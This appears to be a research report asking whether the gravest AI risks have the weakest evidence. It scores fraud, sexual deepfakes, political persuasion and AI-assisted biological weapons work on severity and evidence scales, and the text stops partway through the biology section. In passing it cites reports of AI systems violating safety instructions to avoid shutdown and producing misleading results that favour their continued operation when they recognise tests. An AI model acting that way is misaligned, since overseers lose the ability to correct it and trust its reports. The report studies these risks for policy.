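# Do the gravest AI risks have the weakest evidence?

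## The claimed relation and how to test it

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to write scams and to fake voices and sexual images. Governments worry that it could help a small group build a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that future systems will escape human control. These harms range from an emptied bank account to human extinction, and the evidence for them also varies. Fraud has victims and records, whereas the evidence for an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control so far comes from tests and arguments. People who compare AI risks tend to notice this pattern. The general claim, which this report calls the inverse relation, is that the more severe an AI risk is, the weaker the evidence for it. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what counts as severe, what counts as evidence, and which risks are compared.

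### Where the claim comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research to which over 100 experts contributed, comes closest to an official statement of the relation. In its introduction, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on AI risks uneven. They write that harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical support, while the evidence for other risks, particularly those that future AI capabilities might bring, consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. That passage separates risks by when they arise. Only the executive summary mentions severity, saying that some risks already have documented harms while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". This is close to the inverse relation, but it does not say that the documented risks are mild.

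The first edition of the survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sorted risks in a similar way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) condenses that edition into two groups. The first group has clear evidence of harm and includes scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations. The second has unclear but growing evidence and includes large labour-market effects, AI-enabled hacking, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it). The second group looks graver than the first. But about a year later, Bengio and colleagues placed cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks with robust evidence, although hacking had not become less dangerous. Loss of control remained among the risks with weaker evidence. The first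 edition described its probability as particularly contested compared with other AI risks, partly because the available evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, ties severity more closely to a lack of clear evidence. It sets out a plan for artificial general intelligence, defined as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper argues that developers can't wait for a severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. They must prepare before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make the harm possible, so severe harms "necessarily" come with an evidence dilemma.

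The evidence dilemma is the policymaker's version of the same problem. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work or that do damage, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed until it is too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, describes governments as facing the same choice. But the dilemma concerns the evidence available when a decision has to be made. Shah and colleagues' argument implies that evidence will be thin when preparation for a severe harm has to start, but not that evidence gets thinner as the harm gets worse, or that milder harms have good evidence. Among severe risks, Shah and colleagues give priority to those for which they can foresee how the dangerous capability would arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research.

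El Louadi (2025) gives a sceptic's version of the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025. He divides AI risks into an "observable" level, containing job displacement, amplified bias and concentrated power, and a "speculative" level, containing misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI that redesigns itself in ever faster rounds). His table compares the levels on evidence, nearness in time, tractability and current impact, but not on severity. Concentrated power might well rate as severe, which would put a grave risk on the observable level. Some of the evidence has also changed since he wrote. El Louadi counted autonomous strategic awareness among the things that nobody had observed, but by July 2026 the UN panel was describing a growing ability of leading systems to recognise test environments and produce misleading results that favour their continued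 operation.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who disagreed most about the probability of the most extreme outcomes. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization have no historical base rates, whereas cybercrime has precedents that can anchor an estimate. This fits the inverse relation fairly well. The UN panel's list of evidence gaps fits it less well. The panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about biological and chemical misuse by non-state groups, or about AI's effects on productivity and the labour market, which few people would consider as grave as a pandemic.

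These authors say that the evidence is uneven, and several add that it is thinner for future risks. None of them claims that graver risks have weaker evidence. That claim needs the further premise that future risks are also the graver ones, which may be right but is an empirical matter that one can check case by case.

The answer matters for policy because governments that act before proof usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before certainty but needs a trigger. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which concerns possible suffering in AI systems, says that precautions start when a probability passes some threshold, that where to place the threshold is a thorny question, and that someone who cannot tell which side of it a case falls on cannot apply the principle with confidence. If the trigger is an amount of evidence, the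 inverse relation would put the worst risks furthest below it, and they would get attention last. If the trigger is a probability, weak evidence makes it unclear whether those risks pass the threshold, so the principle is still hard to apply. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks, and note that calls for "evidence-based policy" also served to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. One response is to lower the bar for catastrophes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which would justify regulating an existential threat without conclusive evidence of it. The drawback is that people could use such a rule to justify regulation with a frightening but unsupported story, and this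 is a bigger problem if better evidence about grave risks could have been gathered.

### Scoring severity and evidence

Severity means how bad a scenario would be if it happened. It is separate from how likely the scenario is, a distinction that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats as basic to risk analysis, since an improbable event of very high severity can be just as worrying as a probable one. Saeri and colleagues, most of whose core team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, provide a usable scale. They adapted it from two earlier frameworks for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. It has five levels:

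| Severity | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

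Eight more columns of the rubric cover harms such as damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. Under the rubric, a blackout across several cities counts as severe and one across several countries as catastrophic. An authoritarian takeover counts as severe, while global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic.

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally started "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but found in pilot testing that some risks already cost more than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion without extending the level below it. Since they raised it on purpose, it seems sensible to count a loss in the gap as severe. The pilot finding also shows why a score should apply to a single scenario rather than a year's total, since a scam that costs a pensioner $8,000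 is negligible on this scale but a year's cybercrime is at least severe.

The amount of money the scale treats as equivalent to one casualty also changes between levels. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both equate one casualty with $1 million. Level 5, the highest, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Relative to a deadly disaster, a purely financial one therefore reaches level 5 more easily than it reaches the lower levels. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not match across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

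Severity should also stay apart from expected severity, which averages severity over how likely each level of harm is. The survey collected the latter. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels, which gives an average of

E = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

where p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm, and so on. Suppose that one risk has an 80% chance of doing almost nothing and a 20% chance of killing over a million people. Its expected severity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. A risk that is certain to do minor harm scores 2. A ranking by expected severity would put the second risk first, and would be of little use for finding out whether the worst outcomes have the weakest evidence, because doubts about likelihood have already pulled the score down.

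Four levels are enough to grade the evidence. Level 1 is argument and expert judgement alone. Forecasts and surveys belong here however many experts take part, and Saeri and colleagues describe their own probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies. At level 2, somebody has run a controlled test of a step towards the harm. A typical test compares novices who use a chatbot with novices who use a search engine to measure uplift, the improvement that AI gives over other tools. At level 3, such a step has occurred in real use but the harm has not followed. For example, an intruder uses an AI tool to get into a power company's network, but the power supply is not interrupted. At level 4, the harm itself has happened, with AI among its causes, and there is a record of it.

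These levels measure how close the observations come to the harm, not how well the work was done, so a careful laboratory trial at level 2 may deserve more trust than a hasty news story at level 4. A harm can also reach level 4 without good figures on it. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-enabled scams and non-consensual sexual imagery well documented, but find that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Human extinction could never reach the top of the scale, because nobody would be left to document it.

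### What the evidence is evidence of

The phrase "evidence for a risk" combines three separate questions: whether an event of this kind can do so much harm, whether AI makes it more likely, and whether someone or something will bring it about.

A little notation shows how they fit together. Let H be the harm that a successful attack would do, a the probability that someone attempts it, and s the probability that an attempt succeeds. The subscript 1 stands for a world with AI and 0 for a world with older tools only. If H is the same in both worlds, the expected harm that AI adds is

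H × (a₁s₁ − a₀s₀).

Historians of pandemics can say a lot about H. An uplift trial compares s₁ with s₀, usually for one step of the work, but does not measure a. Evidence about a has to come from other sources, such as what terrorist groups have tried to do. Strong evidence on one term cannot make up for ignorance about another, because a tenfold rise in s adds nothing if nobody ever makes the attempt. The terms apply differently to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The system takes the attacker's place, so a₀ is zero, and the argument is about whether a system would try and whether it could succeed.

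People who disagree about a risk are often answering different questions. Someone who calls the evidence for engineered pandemics strong may be thinking of influenza in 1918, while someone who calls it weak may be thinking of how few groups have seriously tried to cause one. To keep the comparison fair, the four evidence levels have to score the part that involves AI, which the second and third questions cover. Otherwise, an AI-enabled pandemic would reach level 4 because of past natural pandemics, which show how many people a pathogen can kill but nothing about chatbots. Even level 4 evidence about AI can leave the second question partly open. For example, the victim of a cloned voice might also have fallen for an ordinary phone call.

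The strength of evidence is also separate from its direction. A good study can strengthen the evidence about a risk by showing that the risk is small. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument for safety, in which testers try to draw a dangerous capability out of a model, fail, and conclude that the model cannot do the harm. That is level 2 evidence that the risk is lower. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report early evidence of no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The direction therefore depends on which workers one asks about. Readers can easily mistake an evidence level for a measure of danger if the direction isn't given with it.

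El Louadi makes a Bayesian argument that sixty years without an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by machines, should make people more sceptical about near-term catastrophe. The size of such an update depends on the probability of having seen nothing if the danger is real, divided by the probability of having seen nothing if it is not. For fraud this ratio would be tiny, because the tools and the motive are widespread, so a complete absence of AI-enabled fraud would be strong evidence that the risk was not real. For loss of control the ratio is much nearer to one. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. If the danger begins only beyond a level of capability that no system has reached, believers and sceptics would both expect no incidents so far, and their absence should not change either group's view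 much. El Louadi's argument becomes stronger only as systems pass the level at which loss of control should start to appear.

### Four combinations and five cases

If levels 4 and 5 on the severity scale count as high, and levels 3 and 4 on the evidence scale count as strong, a scenario can fall into one of four combinations. Two fit the inverse relation. These are low severity with strong evidence, such as a scam with a cloned voice, and high severity with weak evidence, such as human extinction through loss of control. The other two count against it. High severity with strong evidence would arise if, for instance, attackers had already used AI to take real steps towards a national blackout. The worry that people who rely on AI tools lose some skill in critical thinking could be an example of low severity with weak evidence, since Bengio and colleagues find only early evidence for it.

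The claimed relation is a tendency, so refuting it would take many scenarios that don't fit, not just one. The literature is a biased guide to how common such scenarios are, because researchers have little reason to write about harms that are both trivial and speculative.

The test covers five cases. Four are pathways, or broad routes from AI to harm. The fifth is a group of structural risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across society rather than from a single attack or failure. Each case has an ordinary scenario, which is a typical harm of its kind, and an extreme scenario, which is the worst that people seriously discuss.

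| Case | Ordinary scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, sexual deepfakes and political persuasion | A scam or a sexual deepfake with one victim | AI persuasion that decides a national election or destroys agreement on basic facts |
| Biological weapons | A small attack with a known pathogen or toxin, planned with AI help | An engineered pandemic that kills over a million people |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | An intrusion that disrupts one hospital or utility | A long blackout across several countries |
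| Misaligned AI behaviour | An AI agent that ignores its instructions and damages someone's data or systems | Loss of control, possibly ending in human extinction |
| Structural risks | Fewer openings for young workers in exposed occupations | A lasting concentration of power, or people losing their influence over the economy and the state |

The word "ordinary" fits biological weapons poorly, because attacks of any size are rare, but each case still needs an ordinary scenario as well as an extreme one. Without both, we would be comparing the mildest fraud with the worst pandemic, and the inverse relation would be true more or less by construction. Having both lets us test whether the extreme scenario has weaker evidence than the ordinary one within a case, and whether the graver kinds of risk have weaker evidence than the milder kinds across cases. The first could hold in every case while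 the second failed. The relation would then be about the size of events, and would do little to help a regulator decide whether to trust the evidence on cyberattacks more than the evidence on misalignment.

The three middle cases are the most likely to break the pattern, since each can lead to catastrophe and each is already supported by more than argument. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UN panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. How far the evidence supports the extreme scenario, and not only the ordinary one, has to be judged separately for each case.

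## Fraud, sexual deepfakes and political persuasion

People who say that the evidence on AI is best where the damage is smallest usually have fraud and sexual deepfakes in mind. (A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, video or recording of a real person.) These harms have already happened many times. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who transferred millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. Political persuasion can use the same kind of content, but there is little sign that AI has changed the result of a national election, even though it is very good at changing minds in experiments.

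### What fraud victims report

The newest official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, involving $893 million in reported losses. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. The FBI did not record AI separately in 2023 or 2024, so the numbers don't yet show a trend.

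The average loss was just under $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Fake investments raise the average, accounting for 4,356 of the AI-related complaints but $632 million of the losses, or about $145,000 each. The fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements. The remaining complaints average about $14,500, and those about extortion less than $1,700. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses. Distress scams, which include the familiar call in a relative's cloned voice, account for only just over $5 million of the losses, according to the FBI.

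On the severity scale, the average loss is minor (level 2) and the average extortion loss is negligible (level 1), but the year's total is severe (level 4). Level 4 begins at $100 million, or about 2,500 average losses, and the FBI received almost nine times that many complaints. Scoring losses per victim still makes sense for comparing scenarios, but a finance ministry deciding where to spend money would have good reason to look at the total. By that measure, AI-enabled fraud is a severe harm that certainly occurs, which counts against the inverse relation between severity and evidence.

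The total is uncertain. It may be too low, because embarrassed victims often don't complain and others never notice that AI played a part. The FBI says investment fraud as a whole cost victims over $8 billion, and infers from the gap between that figure and the $632 million that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't establish this, because it would also appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. The total may also be too high. It depends on what complainants mention, so it might include fake trading schemes that were only advertised as AI-powered. No one knows how many of these victims would have lost the money to an older trick.

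Figures on AI-generated fakes in general are no more reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that most of them come from incident databases rather than systematic measurement of whole populations. One such database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, records many more incidents per month than it did in 2021, but the number of reports also rises when people pay more attention to such incidents.

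### Sexual deepfakes

Financial loss is a poor measure of harm here. The FBI's AI-related complaints included 214 about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866. Those losses would count as negligible in the financial column of the severity scale, although nobody would consider the crimes themselves negligible.

Surveys give a better idea of how many people these images affect. Bengio and colleagues cite one of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That is about 350 people, so a fairly small number of misunderstood questions could change the figure considerably. Among adults in the United Kingdom, 15% say they have seen pornographic deepfakes. Another study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and the vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph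 into a nude, explicitly target women. Schools have reported pupils using such apps on their classmates, though how often this happens is unclear. These figures measure different things (being depicted, having seen an image, the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic), and none gives the number of new victims per year.

AI's part in the harm is clearer in sexual deepfakes than in fraud, because the image is itself the harm and AI produced it. The image can hurt the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. Some of these images would exist without AI, since people could edit photographs long before it, but an app lets a schoolchild with no skill make them with much less effort.

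### Persuasion in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect of persuasion is the difference from a control group that chatted about something non-political.

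The human persuaders had every reason to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI beat every group:

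| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly, averaged 294 words a message to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.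 Both findings would help someone who wanted to spread falsehoods. But this method only works on people who will read several long messages about policy, and participants in a paid study are more willing to do that than most voters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the increase of about 7 pence achieved by the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

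Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new decision to donate, made about four and a half months after the original one.

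Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

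Velez and colleagues converted their results into the share of people who take one side of a two-sided question, whereas the points in the table measure average movement along a 100-point scale. The 21 therefore does not mean that their open conversation was far more powerful than the ones with debaters' rivals. The comparison that matters is within the experiment, where the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations).

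This could be because the covert chatbot had to hide its purpose, because it could argue only when the subject arose, or both. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't separate their effects. That hardly matters for predicting effects on society, because a real covert campaign would face both limits. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

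A 1-point shift could still be harmful. Some elections are decided by less, and a company whose chatbot reached much of the electorate could shift every user's views slightly at almost no cost. But such a campaign would require control over a widely used model. The 1 point also concerns views on a single economic policy, and people might not change their vote as readily.

### Persuasion in elections

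In a few experiments, researchers have asked people directly how they would vote. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in ten in the other two countries. In follow-ups a month later, about a third of the persuasive effect remained in the United States and about half in Britain. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

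Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, found that the American presidential election of 2024 did not bring the flood of AI-made deception that many experts had expected, especially after voters in New Hampshire received a call imitating President Biden's voice. False stories circulated widely, but mostly through older means such as written posts and real images out of context.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times its 2024 level. Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One fabricated video showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed his fellow Democrat James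 Talarico defacing a Bible, but both men won. Foreign governments also tried to influence the elections but had trouble finding an audience, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Three groups of accounts with links to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

The midterms are a weak test of whether AI persuasion works. Nobody knows how the Republican candidates would have done without the advertisements. AI has its advantage in conversation, which the advertisements didn't offer, and several were so absurd that voters were unlikely to mistake them for real footage. The strategists who told NHPR that the advertisements had not been pivotal were giving professional opinions, and one of them expects AI advertisements in 2028 to be impossible to tell from ordinary ones.

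Some campaigns did use conversational AI, and their experience suggests why an impressive ability can have so little effect. Suppose that a campaign sends N messages, that a share c of them lead to a conversation, that a share e of those conversations change a vote, and that a share d of that effect lasts until polling day. The campaign then gains

N × c × e × d votes.

Experiments measure e, and some also measure d, but they effectively set c to 1 because they recruit people who have agreed to talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports figures from one Democratic firm, which sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, so c was a little over 1%. If one conversation in 25 changed a vote, and a third of that effect lasted, the firm would have gained fewer than 500 votes. This estimate is rough, because people may not vote as they say they will and the firm's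 chatbots did not always try to change minds. Five hundred votes could decide a local race, but they would decide a national one only if it were extraordinarily close. A campaign could send a hundred times as many texts, but its opponents could do the same.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a firmer conclusion. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see it working. Since we don't, he concludes that the ability measured in studies does not carry over to the real world. The strength of this argument depends on how large an effect we would notice. An AI campaign that moved 10% of voters would probably have produced a result that surprised the pollsters, and the Democrats' large victory in 2026 was roughly what many polls had predicted. But with such a wide margin, a shift of 1% would have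 been invisible. The elections held so far are therefore decent evidence against large effects and almost no evidence about small ones. The UK AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the experiments with debaters, also sees little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, but warns that this may change.

### Severity and evidence levels

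| Scenario | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One AI-enabled scam | 2 | 4 |
| One sexual deepfake | 2 | 4 |
| AI-made falsehoods decide a national election | 4 | 3 |
| AI-made falsehoods set off a bank run | 4 | 2 |

The score for a scam is based on the average loss, although a scam that costs a company several million dollars would score level 3. Scoring a sexual deepfake at level 2 is a judgement. The victim may suffer no injury or financial loss, but the harm can be serious and lasting, so level 1 would be too low.

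The severity of a wrongly decided election depends on what the winner does. If courts and the next election still constrain the new government, level 3 might be enough. The extreme scenario has to include a winner who removes those constraints, and the scale counts an authoritarian takeover as level 4. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also rated false information as highly severe. The evidence reaches level 3 because campaigns and foreign governments have already shown voters AI-made falsehoods, though as far as anyone can tell these have not decided a national election. By the cut-offs set out earlier, this is a severe risk with strong evidence, so it counts against the inverse relation. But it is not a very good counterexample, because making and circulating a false video is the easy step. Support for the harder step, changing enough votes, comes from experiments, and what we know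 of real elections suggests that the effect is small.

There is less evidence for the slower danger that people stop agreeing on basic facts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that this gradual loss of trust is the bigger threat, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss genuine recordings. Election results can't show whether he is right. His own research on deepfakes gives the idea some support, but the claim that doubts about recordings could lead to a society without shared facts still rests largely on argument, so the evidence is level 2 at most.

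A bank run could easily cost more than $100 million, which makes it severe. Bengio and colleagues cite a controlled study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, so a fake recording of a bank's chief executive would probably fool many customers. The study didn't test whether customers would then withdraw their money. The experiments on political opinion are little help with that question, because a depositor who doubts the recording may still withdraw her money if she expects other customers to believe it.

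## AI help with biological weapons

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520, so the evidence that disease can kill millions doesn't depend on AI experiments. People disagree about how much AI would increase an attacker's chance of success and whether anyone would attempt an attack.

Researchers have measured how much AI helps through written tests, computer exercises and laboratory work. The advantage shrinks as the setting becomes more realistic. The models beat most virologists on written tests, but in the laboratory, novices with access to them finished the work no more often than novices without it.

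### Written tests and computer exercises

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a non-profit. Its 322 questions ask what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which virologists learn mostly through lab work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the newest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

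The experts are more accurate than their 22% score suggests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the answer must pick out every true one. If an expert judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, and the errors are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only 0.78⁶, or about 22%, of the time. A model that judges about 91% of the statements correctly would score 57%. The models do outperform the experts, but their lead on any single piece of advice may be much smaller than the headline scores suggest.

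The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the questions that need no images, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. In a written question, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not know that anything is wrong.

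Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested how novices perform when they have to question the AI themselves. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks on which they could use AI and tasks on which they had only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. They worked on long computer-based problems, and each usually did one problem, either with AI or with only the internet.

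Access to AI made participants 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the eight sets using the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Hindustan Times reports that the novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the experts scored 22%. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

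These comparisons are less precise than they look. The results on the written questions come from ten people, who knew when they were working without AI. They were paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, so they may not have tried as hard without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of a fourfold difference.

The more important finding for biological weapons is that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices asked poor questions or couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so they didn't get all the help the models could give. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a written test can waste a week's work in a laboratory, and the person may not find out why.

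### The laboratory trial

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the real worry. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the experiment as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

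*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

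AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The most reasonable reading is that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

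The trial does not rule out a large benefit from AI. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group needed 13 to show a statistically significant benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if the models of mid-2025 doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

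The results rule out a fivefold improvement, which would have produced about 25 finishers in the AI group. Only four finished, too few to explain by chance. The group sizes and results are also hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about seven percentage points in the share of people who finished.

Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group would finish. The trial rules out the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, but not the predicted ratio of 2.25. The forecasters certainly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear whether they also overestimated the relative help from AI.

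Seven percentage points would be a small effect in many trials, but in the notation used earlier, any rise in the chance of success is multiplied by the harm H. If H were a million deaths, and if finishing the tasks were the same as causing a pandemic, seven points would mean 70,000 more expected deaths per attempt. Finishing the tasks is far from causing a pandemic. The participants worked with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to acquire materials or set anything up. They did the tasks separately, some of them in simplified form. The trial therefore probably overstates how far a novice could get towards a weapon, with or without AI.

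The trial may also understate how much AI can help. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though this might have helped them find their mistakes. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users at growing cells, which suggests that most participants had not learned to use it well. METR (2026), an AI-testing organisation that one of the trial's senior authors belonged to, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, but concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from the written tests.

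A more realistic trial would face legal obstacles. Bengio and colleagues explain that research on AI help with weapons could breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless stand-ins. Defensive research faces the same problem. Hindustan Times reports that a Microsoft team designed modified genetic sequences to test a safety check, but did not make any of them after a warning that doing so might be seen as weapons development.

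### Wrong advice, and newer models

One explanation for the disappointing laboratory result was that people cannot learn hands-on laboratory skills by chatting with a model. If so, better models would not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND checked this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

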